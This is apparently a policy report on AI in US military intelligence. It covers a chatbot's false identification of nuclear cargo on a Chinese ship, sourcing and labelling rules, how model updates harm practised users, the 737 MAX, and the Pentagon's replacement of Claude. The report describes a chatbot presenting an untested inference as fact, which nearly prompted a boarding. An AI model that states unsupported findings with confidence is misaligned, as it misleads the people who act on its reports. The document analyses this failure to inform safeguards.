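| Provenance label on the claim | That a chatbot, not a person, identified the cargo | Seconds if the software adds it, a minute or two by hand | Readers stop noticing it, or someone drops it from the summary |
| Confidence statement | That the finding rested on an inference nobody had tested | 10 to 30 minutes | The analyst believes the chatbot and writes "high confidence" |
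| Required second source | Probably the error itself | An hour if a specialist is available, a day or more for new intelligence | The second source turns out to repeat the first |

A label gives the next reader a reason to ask a question but doesn't correct any errors itself, and its wording determines whether the question is useful. "Produced with AI assistance" would cover both an analyst who used a chatbot to fix the spelling and one who let it identify a nuclear cargo. Under its AI Acceleration Strategy, the Pentagon wants to give AI tools to some three million people, so a label that broad would soon appear on almost everything. A more useful label would be "Chatbot identified the cargo; no person has compared this with the manifest." The label also has to be next to the claim, because an officer who copies one sentence into a briefing won't copy a label at the top of the page.

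The confidence statement looks like the weakest of the three here. It would have helped somewhat by making the analyst stop and think. But the analyst had apparently accepted the answer, and in the Wharton experiments people with a chatbot felt surer of themselves even when it was often wrong. A better version would require a reason along with the rating. An analyst who had to complete the sentence "I believe this is enrichment equipment because..." would notice if the only reason was that the chatbot said so.

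A second source would have been the check most likely to stop the report, provided that somebody defined "second source" carefully. The chatbot's answer could already be counted as having several sources, since it combined the manifest reporting with intercepts and public information, but possibly none of them supported the claim about what the material was. The rule should require separate evidence on that point, such as an engineer's reading of the part numbers or the manufacturer's own description of the goods, reviewed by someone who has not seen the chatbot's answer.

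The search must also exclude the false report, which circulated widely, so copies probably reached several databases. An analyst who asks a chatbot the same question next month could get the old report back as confirmation. Nobody has said whether the military recalled the report or told its readers it was wrong.

There was probably time for all this. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers 42 nautical miles in three hours, and aircraft can easily find it again. The delay would matter more if the ship were about to reach port, but CNN did not say where it was bound, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. Still, there was far more time than the minute the Patriot crew had.

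A command doesn't have time to do the full check on everything it writes. Suppose it issues 200 reports a day, two of which lead somebody to propose using force. If each check takes three hours, checking every report would take 600 hours a day, while checking only those two would take six. So it makes sense to label every AI-derived claim, which takes little work, and to require the second source before anyone launches an aircraft. The officials who stopped the boarding did a similar check, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

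### Sourcing rules for work done with a chatbot

US intelligence agencies have general standards that are relevant to this case. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, as usually described, analysts should explain how good their sources are and how uncertain their conclusions are, and separate what the sources report from what they themselves infer. Under Directive 206, they should cite those sources. It is unclear how far either directive applies to a report from a military command, especially one that passes on information without finished analysis. But an analyst following the spirit of these directives would have recorded what the sources reported about the cargo separately from the chatbot's interpretation of it.

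Rules like these do not suit chatbots well, because a chatbot reads sources rather than being one. It can list genuine intercepts and web pages that do not support its conclusion, and a reviewer who checks only that the list exists will miss the problem. For AI-assisted work, analysts should have to identify the passage that supports each important claim and confirm that they have read it. They should also have to file their question and the chatbot's full answer with the report. This would take almost no effort, and anyone with doubts could quickly see what the report's format had hidden.

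Rules on labelling AI-generated work are patchy. The satellite-image agency marks such work, but no public account of the ship incident mentions a duty for special operations analysts to do the same. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable. That requirement applies to systems and does not tell analysts how to label their reports. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before an operation relies on it.

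### Bad analysts before AI

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not brief the uncertainty behind their data or even ask where the data came from. She thinks AI makes this worse because "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of where the data came from.

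Her first point is a good reason not to treat the false report as a purely technical failure. A ban on chatbots would leave the careless officer in place, and most of the checks above would have been useful thirty years ago. Her second point explains why the old safeguards may no longer be enough. An officer who misread an intercept in 1996 had at least read it, and could usually say which one it was when someone called to ask. An analyst who has read only a chatbot's summary may be unable to tell the caller anything more than the summary says.

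Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but outsiders don't know whether the analyst had any evidence against the chatbot's answer. Pressure to work quickly could also explain much of what happened. Veteran officials told CNN that AI is pushing analysts to produce and distribute intelligence faster, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust the tools. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. The remark about younger analysts is an impression, of a kind that older colleagues tend to form. A command could test it by giving analysts of all ages 20 chatbot answers with the source documents attached, and asking them to find the sentence that supports each claim. In five cases, there would be no such sentence.

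In August, between the incident and CNN's story, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He also said AI was speeding up the analysis that makes some new missions possible. The false report on the ship came from within the military, through that faster analysis, so a commander trained to look for enemy fakes would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

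### The official response

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials within days. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reported that senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the records on the ship and on Minab, and to look for other serious failures that the military had not disclosed. Their letter says that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the false report, but the retellings of CNN's story say only that the reporting on the manifest came from that command. Whose reviewers should have stopped the report depends on whether the command distributed it or only supplied the reporting on the manifest.

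The senators also wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none can rule out human errors. A more practical standard would ensure that every reader can tell which claims rest on AI and whether a person has checked them.

It is not publicly clear whether an inspector general has opened an inquiry, or whether any command has given its analysts new guidance. Congress may soon be able to press harder. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. Warner, Reed and Coons are the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, so they would normally be in line to chair them. Investigators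 could answer most of the open questions with the manifest, the chatbot's log and the report as its readers received it.

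## How an update can make a practised user worse

An analyst who has caught a chatbot inventing a finding has learned something about one version of that chatbot. The developer may replace that version the following week, and some of what the analyst learned will be wrong, even if the new version is better on average. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that updating to a more accurate model can make the person and the model perform worse together.

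*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper on the same work, describes a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. Unless somebody tells her about the change, she will go on trusting its predictions for those patients.

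### A worked example

Suppose the old classifier correctly labels 80 of 100 drone images of vehicles. The operator knows from practice which 80 these are, so she accepts those labels and identifies the other 20 vehicles by eye, getting 18 (90%) right. Together they label 98 of the 100 correctly.

The new version gets 85 of the 100 images right. It correctly labels 15 of the 20 that the old version got wrong, but it mislabels 10 of the 80 that the old version got right. If the operator keeps her habits, she accepts the labels on those same 80 images, 10 of which are now wrong, and still identifies the other 20 herself. With 70 correct from the first group and 18 from the second, the total drops to 88. She would have done better to identify all 100 vehicles by eye.

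How much of the loss she recovers depends on what she learns about the update.

| What the operator knows | Labels she accepts | Images she identifies herself | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 (70 correct) | 20 (18 correct) | 88 |
| Only which images the model newly gets right | 95 (85 correct) | 5 (4.5 correct) | 89.5 |
| Only that something changed, so she stops using the model | 0 | 100 (90 correct) | 90 |
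| Only which images the model newly gets wrong | 70 (70 correct) | 30 (27 correct) | 97 |
| Exactly which 15 images now fail | 85 (85 correct) | 15 (13.5 correct) | 98.5 |

The figures include half points because they are averages over many such batches. Learning about the ten new failures adds nine points, and also learning about the 15 new successes adds only another one and a half. An announcement written to sell the new version would probably mention the successes first.

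The update most harms the operator who knew the old model best. A careless colleague who accepts every label improves from 80 correct out of 100 to 85. An operator in between, who recognises 72 of the old model's 80 successes and 15 of its 20 failures, falls from about 93 correct to about 87 if the new errors are evenly spread.

These figures rest on generous assumptions, above all that the operator knows the model's error boundary, meaning exactly which cases it gets right and which it gets wrong. No operator knows this. The example also assumes that she is equally good at every kind of image, but images the classifier gets wrong may be hard for her too. If she could identify only six of the ten newly failing images, the last row would be 95.5. The other assumptions are that she has enough time, that all errors are equally serious, and that the mix of images stays the same after the update.

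### Measuring compatibility and training for it

Bansal and colleagues write backward compatibility as a fraction:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

In the example, C is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. If the operator's habits stay the same, the team's total is 80 × C + 18, or 88. The new model's overall accuracy is not part of that sum. A version that got 90 images right but lost the same ten of the old model's 80 correct answers would also give a total of 88.

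The score gives equal weight to every object the old version labelled correctly and the new one mislabels, whether it is a crane or a hospital. It also counts new errors in cases the user would have checked anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a narrower kind of compatibility that requires only that the new version introduce no errors where a particular user trusts the old one. This definition is closer to what matters, but a developer with thousands of users cannot find out when each of them trusts the system.

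Ordinary training takes no account of the old version. It minimises a loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals the ordinary loss on cases the old version got right, and zero on all others. The developer chooses its weight, λ. At λ = 1, an error on a case the old version got right carries twice the penalty of the same error elsewhere, and at λ = 3 it carries four times the penalty. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, partly because the new model also learned the old one's mistakes.

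To see how compatible ordinary updates are, they trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The first model in each pair learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000. The second model ranked cases better every time, yet compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%. The lowest figure came from a simple statistical model predicting deaths, where the second version got wrong 60% of the cases the first had got right. A model trained on 200 examples is crude, so updates to a mature product would probably be more compatible. The penalty raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but further gains reduced accuracy more. An armed force could reasonably ask a supplier for the early gains.

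*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) went further and fitted the penalty to individual users. The benefit averaged about 13% but ranged from 4% to 60% depending on the user. Even if personalization worked reliably, it would suit the military badly, because a commander could no longer assume that two analysts who looked at the same image had seen the same label.

### What happened when the model changed during a game

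Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test the effect on people. They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to decide whether box-like objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could either accept it or pay for a computation that was always right. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and paying for the computation left no gain. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so workers could not get better at judging the objects, only at recognising when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

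An update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% from the 75th of 150 rounds. One group got a compatible update. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, the update introduced new errors. For a third group, Marvin still failed on the same kinds of objects, but less often.

Workers who got the compatible update did better than they would have with no update, while those who got the incompatible one did worse, even though their new Marvin was more accurate than the old one. Scores in the incompatible group fell after the update, then levelled off as workers learned where Marvin now failed.

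The payments help to explain why. Over 75 rounds, a worker with perfect knowledge of the old Marvin could earn $2.40, compared with $2.55 for perfect knowledge of the new one. The improvement was worth at most 15 cents, less than a worker lost by accepting one wrong answer. Military decisions often have similar stakes, because one wrong strike can outweigh many quick, correct identifications.

Workers also learned after every round whether they had been right, so they could quickly relearn when Marvin fails. Analysts without that feedback could keep an outdated habit for months.

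A force should still update its models. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a model left alone also gets worse as the world drifts away from its training data. In war, the enemy speeds this up by repainting vehicles and changing their camouflage. The operator's knowledge then goes out of date even though no new version has been released, so she gets no warning. Hatherley also describes sites that each update their own copy of the same system on local data. An operator who moves between two such bases may get different answers for the same image, and may need retraining as much as she would after an update.

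### Old successes that new language models get wrong

Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The share of old successes that flip is 1 − C. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted such flips in five updates to small, freely available language models. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points, but also caused negative flips. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one model chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one programming test, the old models had each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each successor failed on 10 to 17 of those.

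Losses can be much larger. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. The task resembles sorting reports for an analyst. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini and kept the instructions the same, the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones fell from about 58% to about 37%, and 28.0% of the judgements were negative flips.

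The paper describes that 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct judgements, but this can't be right, because losing 28% of 58 points would have lowered accuracy by about 16 points, and it fell by about 21. The figure fits if it is a share of all judgements. In that case, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the judgements its predecessor got right, and C was about 52%. On the same reading, Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong only about 5% of the judgements Gemini 3.7 Flash got right.

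A unit cannot tell from a release's name which kind of update it is getting. The GPT update that did so badly under one set of instructions improved accuracy under another, which broke the task into questions. An analyst with a file of trusted prompts may therefore find that some work better after an update and others worse. A change of supplier, such as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude, could affect how well those prompts work at least as much.

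Sheng and Lu tested whether software could flag flips, the answers that an update had turned from right to wrong. They tried several signals, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved. On a hard multiple-choice test, low confidence picked out a flip over another answer 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers knew which old answers had been right. Users in the field don't know that, and without it the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would get 50%. Flips also occurred in cases where the old model had been sure, so the cases an operator trusts most can go wrong too.

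Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. One of the three trials they describe in detail gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, but they had chosen the risk signal after seeing the results. Keeping the old version as a backup may still be worthwhile, but nobody has a dependable rule for when to switch to it.

Some flips follow from an improvement that users asked for. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that adding categories to an image classifier narrows the gaps between the existing ones, so even confident, correct answers can become wrong. If developers added "drilling rig" to the classifier in the yard example, it might stop mistaking the charity's truck for a launcher but start labelling some real launchers as drilling rigs. The paper's training method protects the old categories, but the model may then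 learn the new ones less well.

### Do users notice, and does it help to tell them?

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that users treat major chatbot releases as changes to a familiar system that affect their trust in it. It advises companies to keep established models available during the transition. Users had read about these public releases, so the discussions do not show whether they would notice an unannounced change.

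Users who know about an update may still misjudge it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people coach a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves and the software swapped in a new version. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

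How well they chose depended on which board they watched. Some saw both versions on the board they had just been correcting. When the update had made the agent worse overall, only 42.0% of their choices were right, which is worse than chance. Others saw the board on which the two versions' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had been shown, so asking operators whether a briefing on an update was helpful would probably not reveal whether it worked.

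Choosing the most striking difference can make a rare failure look typical. Showing the example with a count of how often it occurs would reduce that risk. The participants had also coached the agent themselves and may have wanted to believe they had helped, whereas an analyst has no such stake in a supplier's new version.

The experiment does not show whether a written notice is better than no notice. One group got only a text saying that the agent had changed, but its members had no choice to make, so their judgement could not be compared with anyone else's. In the worked example, telling the operator only that the model has changed gains two points, provided the operator then stops using it altogether.

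Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing what people do. Wang and Yin (2023) found in *Watch Out for Updates* that when an update changed an AI's explanations, people followed its advice about as often as before, even though their trust in it and satisfaction with it could change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of an update that experienced users did not understand is the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software was conventional automation. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. In its first design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when the aircraft was under a high g-force and a sensor registered a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. That design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

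In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Engineers removed the g-force condition and let the software move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could act again five seconds after the pilot had corrected the stabiliser.

News of the change did not reach everyone who needed it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements said they did not. In 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two pilots, the only person prosecuted.

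Pilots of older 737s therefore moved to the MAX after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS. One of their habits no longer worked. Pulling back on the control column stopped the motor from trimming the nose down on the older aircraft, but it did not stop MCAS from doing so on the MAX.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. Eight days later, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false angle reading could make the aircraft trim itself nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. Pilots could reverse this with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it might start again five seconds after they released them. To stop it from restarting, they should follow an existing procedure and turn off two cutout switches. The bulletin also listed the warnings pilots might see. The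 FAA ordered airlines to add the instructions to their flight manuals.

This notice was better than many because it described symptoms and told pilots what to do. But it presented the problem as a sensor fault and did not name MCAS, which Boeing first named in a message to airlines a few days later. The notice also required no simulator practice, and one of the warnings it listed did not work on most of the aircraft.

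On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Its crew used the cutout switches, as the bulletin directed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later accepted that MCAS had helped cause the crash, but argued that the crew could have recovered if they had controlled their speed and followed the procedures correctly. Pilots can know a procedure and still fail to carry it out when they face alarms they have never practised with.

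A 2019 NTSB review found that Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise and correct unwanted nose-down trim. When Boeing tested this in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement in flight. The test pilots did not face the shaking control column or the speed and altitude warnings that came with the real failure. In both crashes, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely, crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulation and judged the result catastrophic.

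When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and act only once per event. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. As with the MAX, any military update that depends on the operator to catch its errors raises the question of whether anyone has tested operators with the whole failure, including everything else that will be on the screen.

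### What a useful change notice contains

A change notice should start with the cases that used to work and no longer do. Testers can find these by running both versions on the same images and listing the images that only the old version gets right. The notice should then tell users what to do in those cases, what has improved, what still fails and what nobody has tested. Operators benefit from any retesting the rules require after a change only if somebody turns the results into instructions like these.

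Bansal and colleagues raise serious objections to relying on notices. Developers may release updates too often for people to keep retraining, a new version can differ in many ways, and developers often cannot summarise the differences in terms a person can understand. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system, and finds limits in every remedy, including regular reports on the model and more compatible updates.

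Even a rough description of the new failures can recover most of the lost accuracy. Suppose testers cannot say which ten images now fail, but know that all ten belong to a group of 20, such as pictures taken in poor light. If the operator identifies all 20 by eye, along with the 20 she always did, the team gets 96 right, 60 from the AI and 36 from her. That recovers eight of the ten lost points, but she has to identify twice as many images herself. If testers cannot describe the failures at all, a notice cannot help much, and the force should probably keep the old version.

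For the specimens below, assume that the ten new failures are all images taken at dusk, the 15 new successes all show vehicles on snow, and the five remaining failures all show vehicles under netting. The operator's notice could read:

> The vehicle classifier changes to a new version at 0600 on 14 March. At dusk, stop relying on the label. The new version gets all 10 of our dusk images wrong, though the old one got them all right. Most of the errors come from labelling cranes and drilling rigs as launchers, sometimes with scores above 0.90. Look at the attached pictures. Identify the vehicle yourself, and if you can't, send it up as "unconfirmed". On snow, the new version got all 15 images right, up from none, but keep identifying these vehicles yourself until we have tested more images. Under netting, it still fails. In other conditions, it got all 70 images right, as the old version did.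 If you see a wrong label anywhere else, hold the image and call the duty engineer.

An operator who follows this gets 97 out of 100 right, not 98.5, because she does not yet use the improvement on snow. This caution is deliberate, because a new version that got one snow image in six wrong could still get 15 out of 15 right by luck. Ten dusk images are also a small sample, but a warning needs less evidence than a permission because a needless check usually takes only time.

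The commander needs to know how much time, and what to decide:

Suppose a unit is due to receive a new version of its vehicle classifier at 0600 on 14 March. The new version gets 85 of 100 test images right, up from 80, but it fails at dusk, when the unit's analysts used to rely on it. The notice to the commander should explain that analysts will now identify dusk images by eye. Manual identifications are expected to rise from 20 to 30 per 100 images, which at five minutes each adds 50 minutes per 100 images. The notice should tell the commander to ask, before approving a strike on a vehicle seen at dusk, what identified it besides the classifier. It should also ask the commander to decide by 13 March whether to add an analyst to the evening shift or accept fewer targets, and mention that the unit may keep the old version until 31 March. Finally, it should state that the new version has not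 been tested with dust, smoke or decoys.

A signature on the update notice would show only that somebody had opened it. The unit could instead run a short reliance drill on the morning of the change, using ten images, three of them taken at dusk and wrongly labelled.

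## Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's systems

In 2026 the Pentagon's leadership ordered staff and contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model, which many of them were using in the war with Iran. For users this was a very large update, since a different model would now run behind software they already knew. Unlike a new version of a classifier, it also meant a change of supplier.

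### The dispute and the dates

Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It argued that existing rules already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A Pentagon statement quoted by Fortune (2026) called the dispute a matter of "one fundamental principle" and objected to a vendor inserting itself into military decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that "we do not believe this action is legally sound", and the company sued.

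| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the ban and a six-month phase-out, which would end on 27 August |
| 3 to 5 March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk (accounts differ on the day) |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gives units 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A second Davies memo restarts the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September |
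| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic on one designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a second designation |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |

The deadline therefore moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two Davies memos almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

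The October statement was a reply to a question from the BBC. People familiar with the matter had told its reporters that staff were still using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC counted from the August deadline and found the delay unexplained. The April memo explains most of that delay. Measured against the 29 September deadline, the Pentagon was at most six days late, and some of the reported use may have been earlier. Davies could also exempt "mission-critical activities" that had no viable alternative, but nobody has said publicly whether she did.

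The courts have not settled the matter. The government made two designations under separate laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found one invalid and an unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one, which was enough to keep Claude out of defence work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the judges found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. An armed force worried about such updates can insist on testing and installing each new version itself, though this would not deal with flaws already in the model.

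On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to it. News reports up to early December mention no decision. If Anthropic wins, agencies might have to undo much of the removal, and users could have to switch systems again, possibly to a newer version of Claude than the one they had learned.

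### What changes behind a familiar screen

Installing another model is quick, and a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). It is harder to change everything that people have built around the old model.

Prompts are the first thing to work less well when another model replaces Claude. Suppose an analyst has spent weeks refining a prompt that tells Claude to list every ship named in a batch of reports and to write "unclear" where a report gives no name. Another model may interpret the same prompt differently and guess the missing names. The list would then be less reliable, but the analyst could mistake it for an improvement because it has no gaps.

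A workflow is a series of automated tasks in which each step passes its output to the next. If the ship list feeds a program that marks vessels on a map, a guessed name becomes a marked vessel. A crude failure, such as output in the wrong format, would at least stop the process. Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, a source told Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times (2026). Pentagon developers also stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

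The pattern of errors changes too. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the West Point study, told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias" early in the transition, because people would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. The magazine expected the heaviest users to be the most exposed, which fits what Bansal and colleagues found in their game. Users may also miss some new errors if they ask a question only once. One contractor said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor also thought Claude was the best model available, but one person's impression is weak evidence about either product.

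Test results are easy to overlook because nothing on the screen depends on them. A test of Maven with Claude measured that model with specific prompts and data, so it is weak evidence of how often the same screens will be right with another model. If a commander remembers hearing that "the summaries are about 95% accurate," that figure describes the system before Claude was replaced.

Kahn described the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting on its own, with no connection to weapons. That limits the danger, because a bad answer had to pass through a person before it could hurt anybody. But in the Chinese ship case there were also people between the chatbot and the boarding party, and they came close to acting on its answer.

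### How the order travelled

The order lost time at each level. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, seven weeks after the second Davies memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors formal notice on 9 July, asking them to report all their uses of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. By then 98 of the 180 days had gone. The laboratory also wanted four weeks in hand for paperwork, so contractors who first heard in July had 54 days. (Some had heard earlier.)

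Even listing the systems that used Claude was hard. Breaking Defense points out that software companies buy from one another, so the user of an application may not know that it contains Claude. For the same reason, nobody could have told all the affected users that their model was about to change.

Press accounts of these orders describe inventories, deadlines and exemptions, but none mentions a duty to retrain users or to retest their work using the replacement. The Air Force's order was less than a page long, so it can hardly have said much about either. New models did have to pass security reviews before they could go on classified networks, and individual commands may have run their own courses. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that a unit that wanted to keep Claude had to submit "a comprehensive risk mitigation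 plan", but apparently a unit that changed models in the middle of a war did not.

The services moved at different speeds. By 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel had said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Other users kept it into the autumn. For several months, officers from different services may therefore have compared answers from the same Maven screens without knowing that different models had produced them.

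Many users resisted the change. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some were "slow-rolling" it and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. A contractor said the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. All of this comes from unnamed people in the first weeks of the change, and people often complain about new software. The accounts still suggest a training problem, because users who expect the old model back soon have little reason to study how the new one fails.

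Indo-Pacific Command had a head start. It had started using AI throughout its headquarters more than a year earlier, relying heavily on Claude. At a conference in Honolulu in March, Bob Stephenson, its director of requirements and resources, asked what happens when an organisation relies on one model and suddenly loses it. He had begun planning the previous September for his staff to be "model-neutral", able to work with any of several models, and said they were now "just going faster", according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026).

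In Stephenson's example, planners sending a ship to launch a missile first have to know whether it has enough fuel to get there, where it can reload, and what state the launcher and the weapon are in. He wants AI agents to work on all of this at once. If the command replaces the model and the new one misreads fuel reports, each later step may still look correct.

### Thirty days to field a model

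Seven weeks before the ban, Hegseth had told the same organisation to change models quickly. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, addressed his AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January, to senior officials and the commanders of its major commands. It directs the chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models can reach users within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the memo as making this "a primary procurement criterion". The office must also report monthly on how fast it deploys AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

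Summaries differ on how strict the target is. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* says that new models must reach users within 30 days. The other two describe a weaker requirement, that suppliers and the department be able to deliver them that quickly, so a commander could presumably still decline a new version. But an office that reports its speed every month has a reason to use that ability routinely.

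People who know these systems gave much longer times for replacing Claude.

| Task | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Put another model on a classified network | Minutes | Scientific American |
| Start moving operations in Iran to another model | More than a month | The Pentagon's AI chief, in March |
| Regain a comparable tool on classified networks | Three months or longer | Unnamed sources, before the ban |
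| Certify a replacement for an existing system | 12 to 18 months | The head of a security company |
| Stop using Claude | Just over seven months | 27 February to 5 October |

The AI chief is Cameron Stanley, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The three-month estimate comes from *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, which adds that operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed in. The longest figure is an estimate by Joe Saunders, chief executive of RunSafe Security, a government contractor that helped the military adopt chatbots. He was talking about replacing one whole system with another, and a new model inside software that is already approved may take less time. The Pentagon stopped using Claude sooner than he estimated, but this doesn't prove him wrong, because nobody has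 said which replacements had full certification by October and which users went without. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Testing is separate from certification and can be fairly fast. To be 95% confident that a model errs less than once in 1,000 cases on one task, a unit needs to see it complete about 3,000 cases without an error. At five minutes each, checking them takes 250 hours, or about eight working days for four analysts. That fits into 30 days if the unit tests only one task and has the cases and correct answers ready beforehand.

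The security approvals seem to be the part that takes months. The strategy tries to shorten them by having organisations accept one another's authorisations, which makes sense, because a second office learns little by repeating the first one's review. But an authorisation covers the system's security, not whether the model can distinguish a drilling rig from a launcher.

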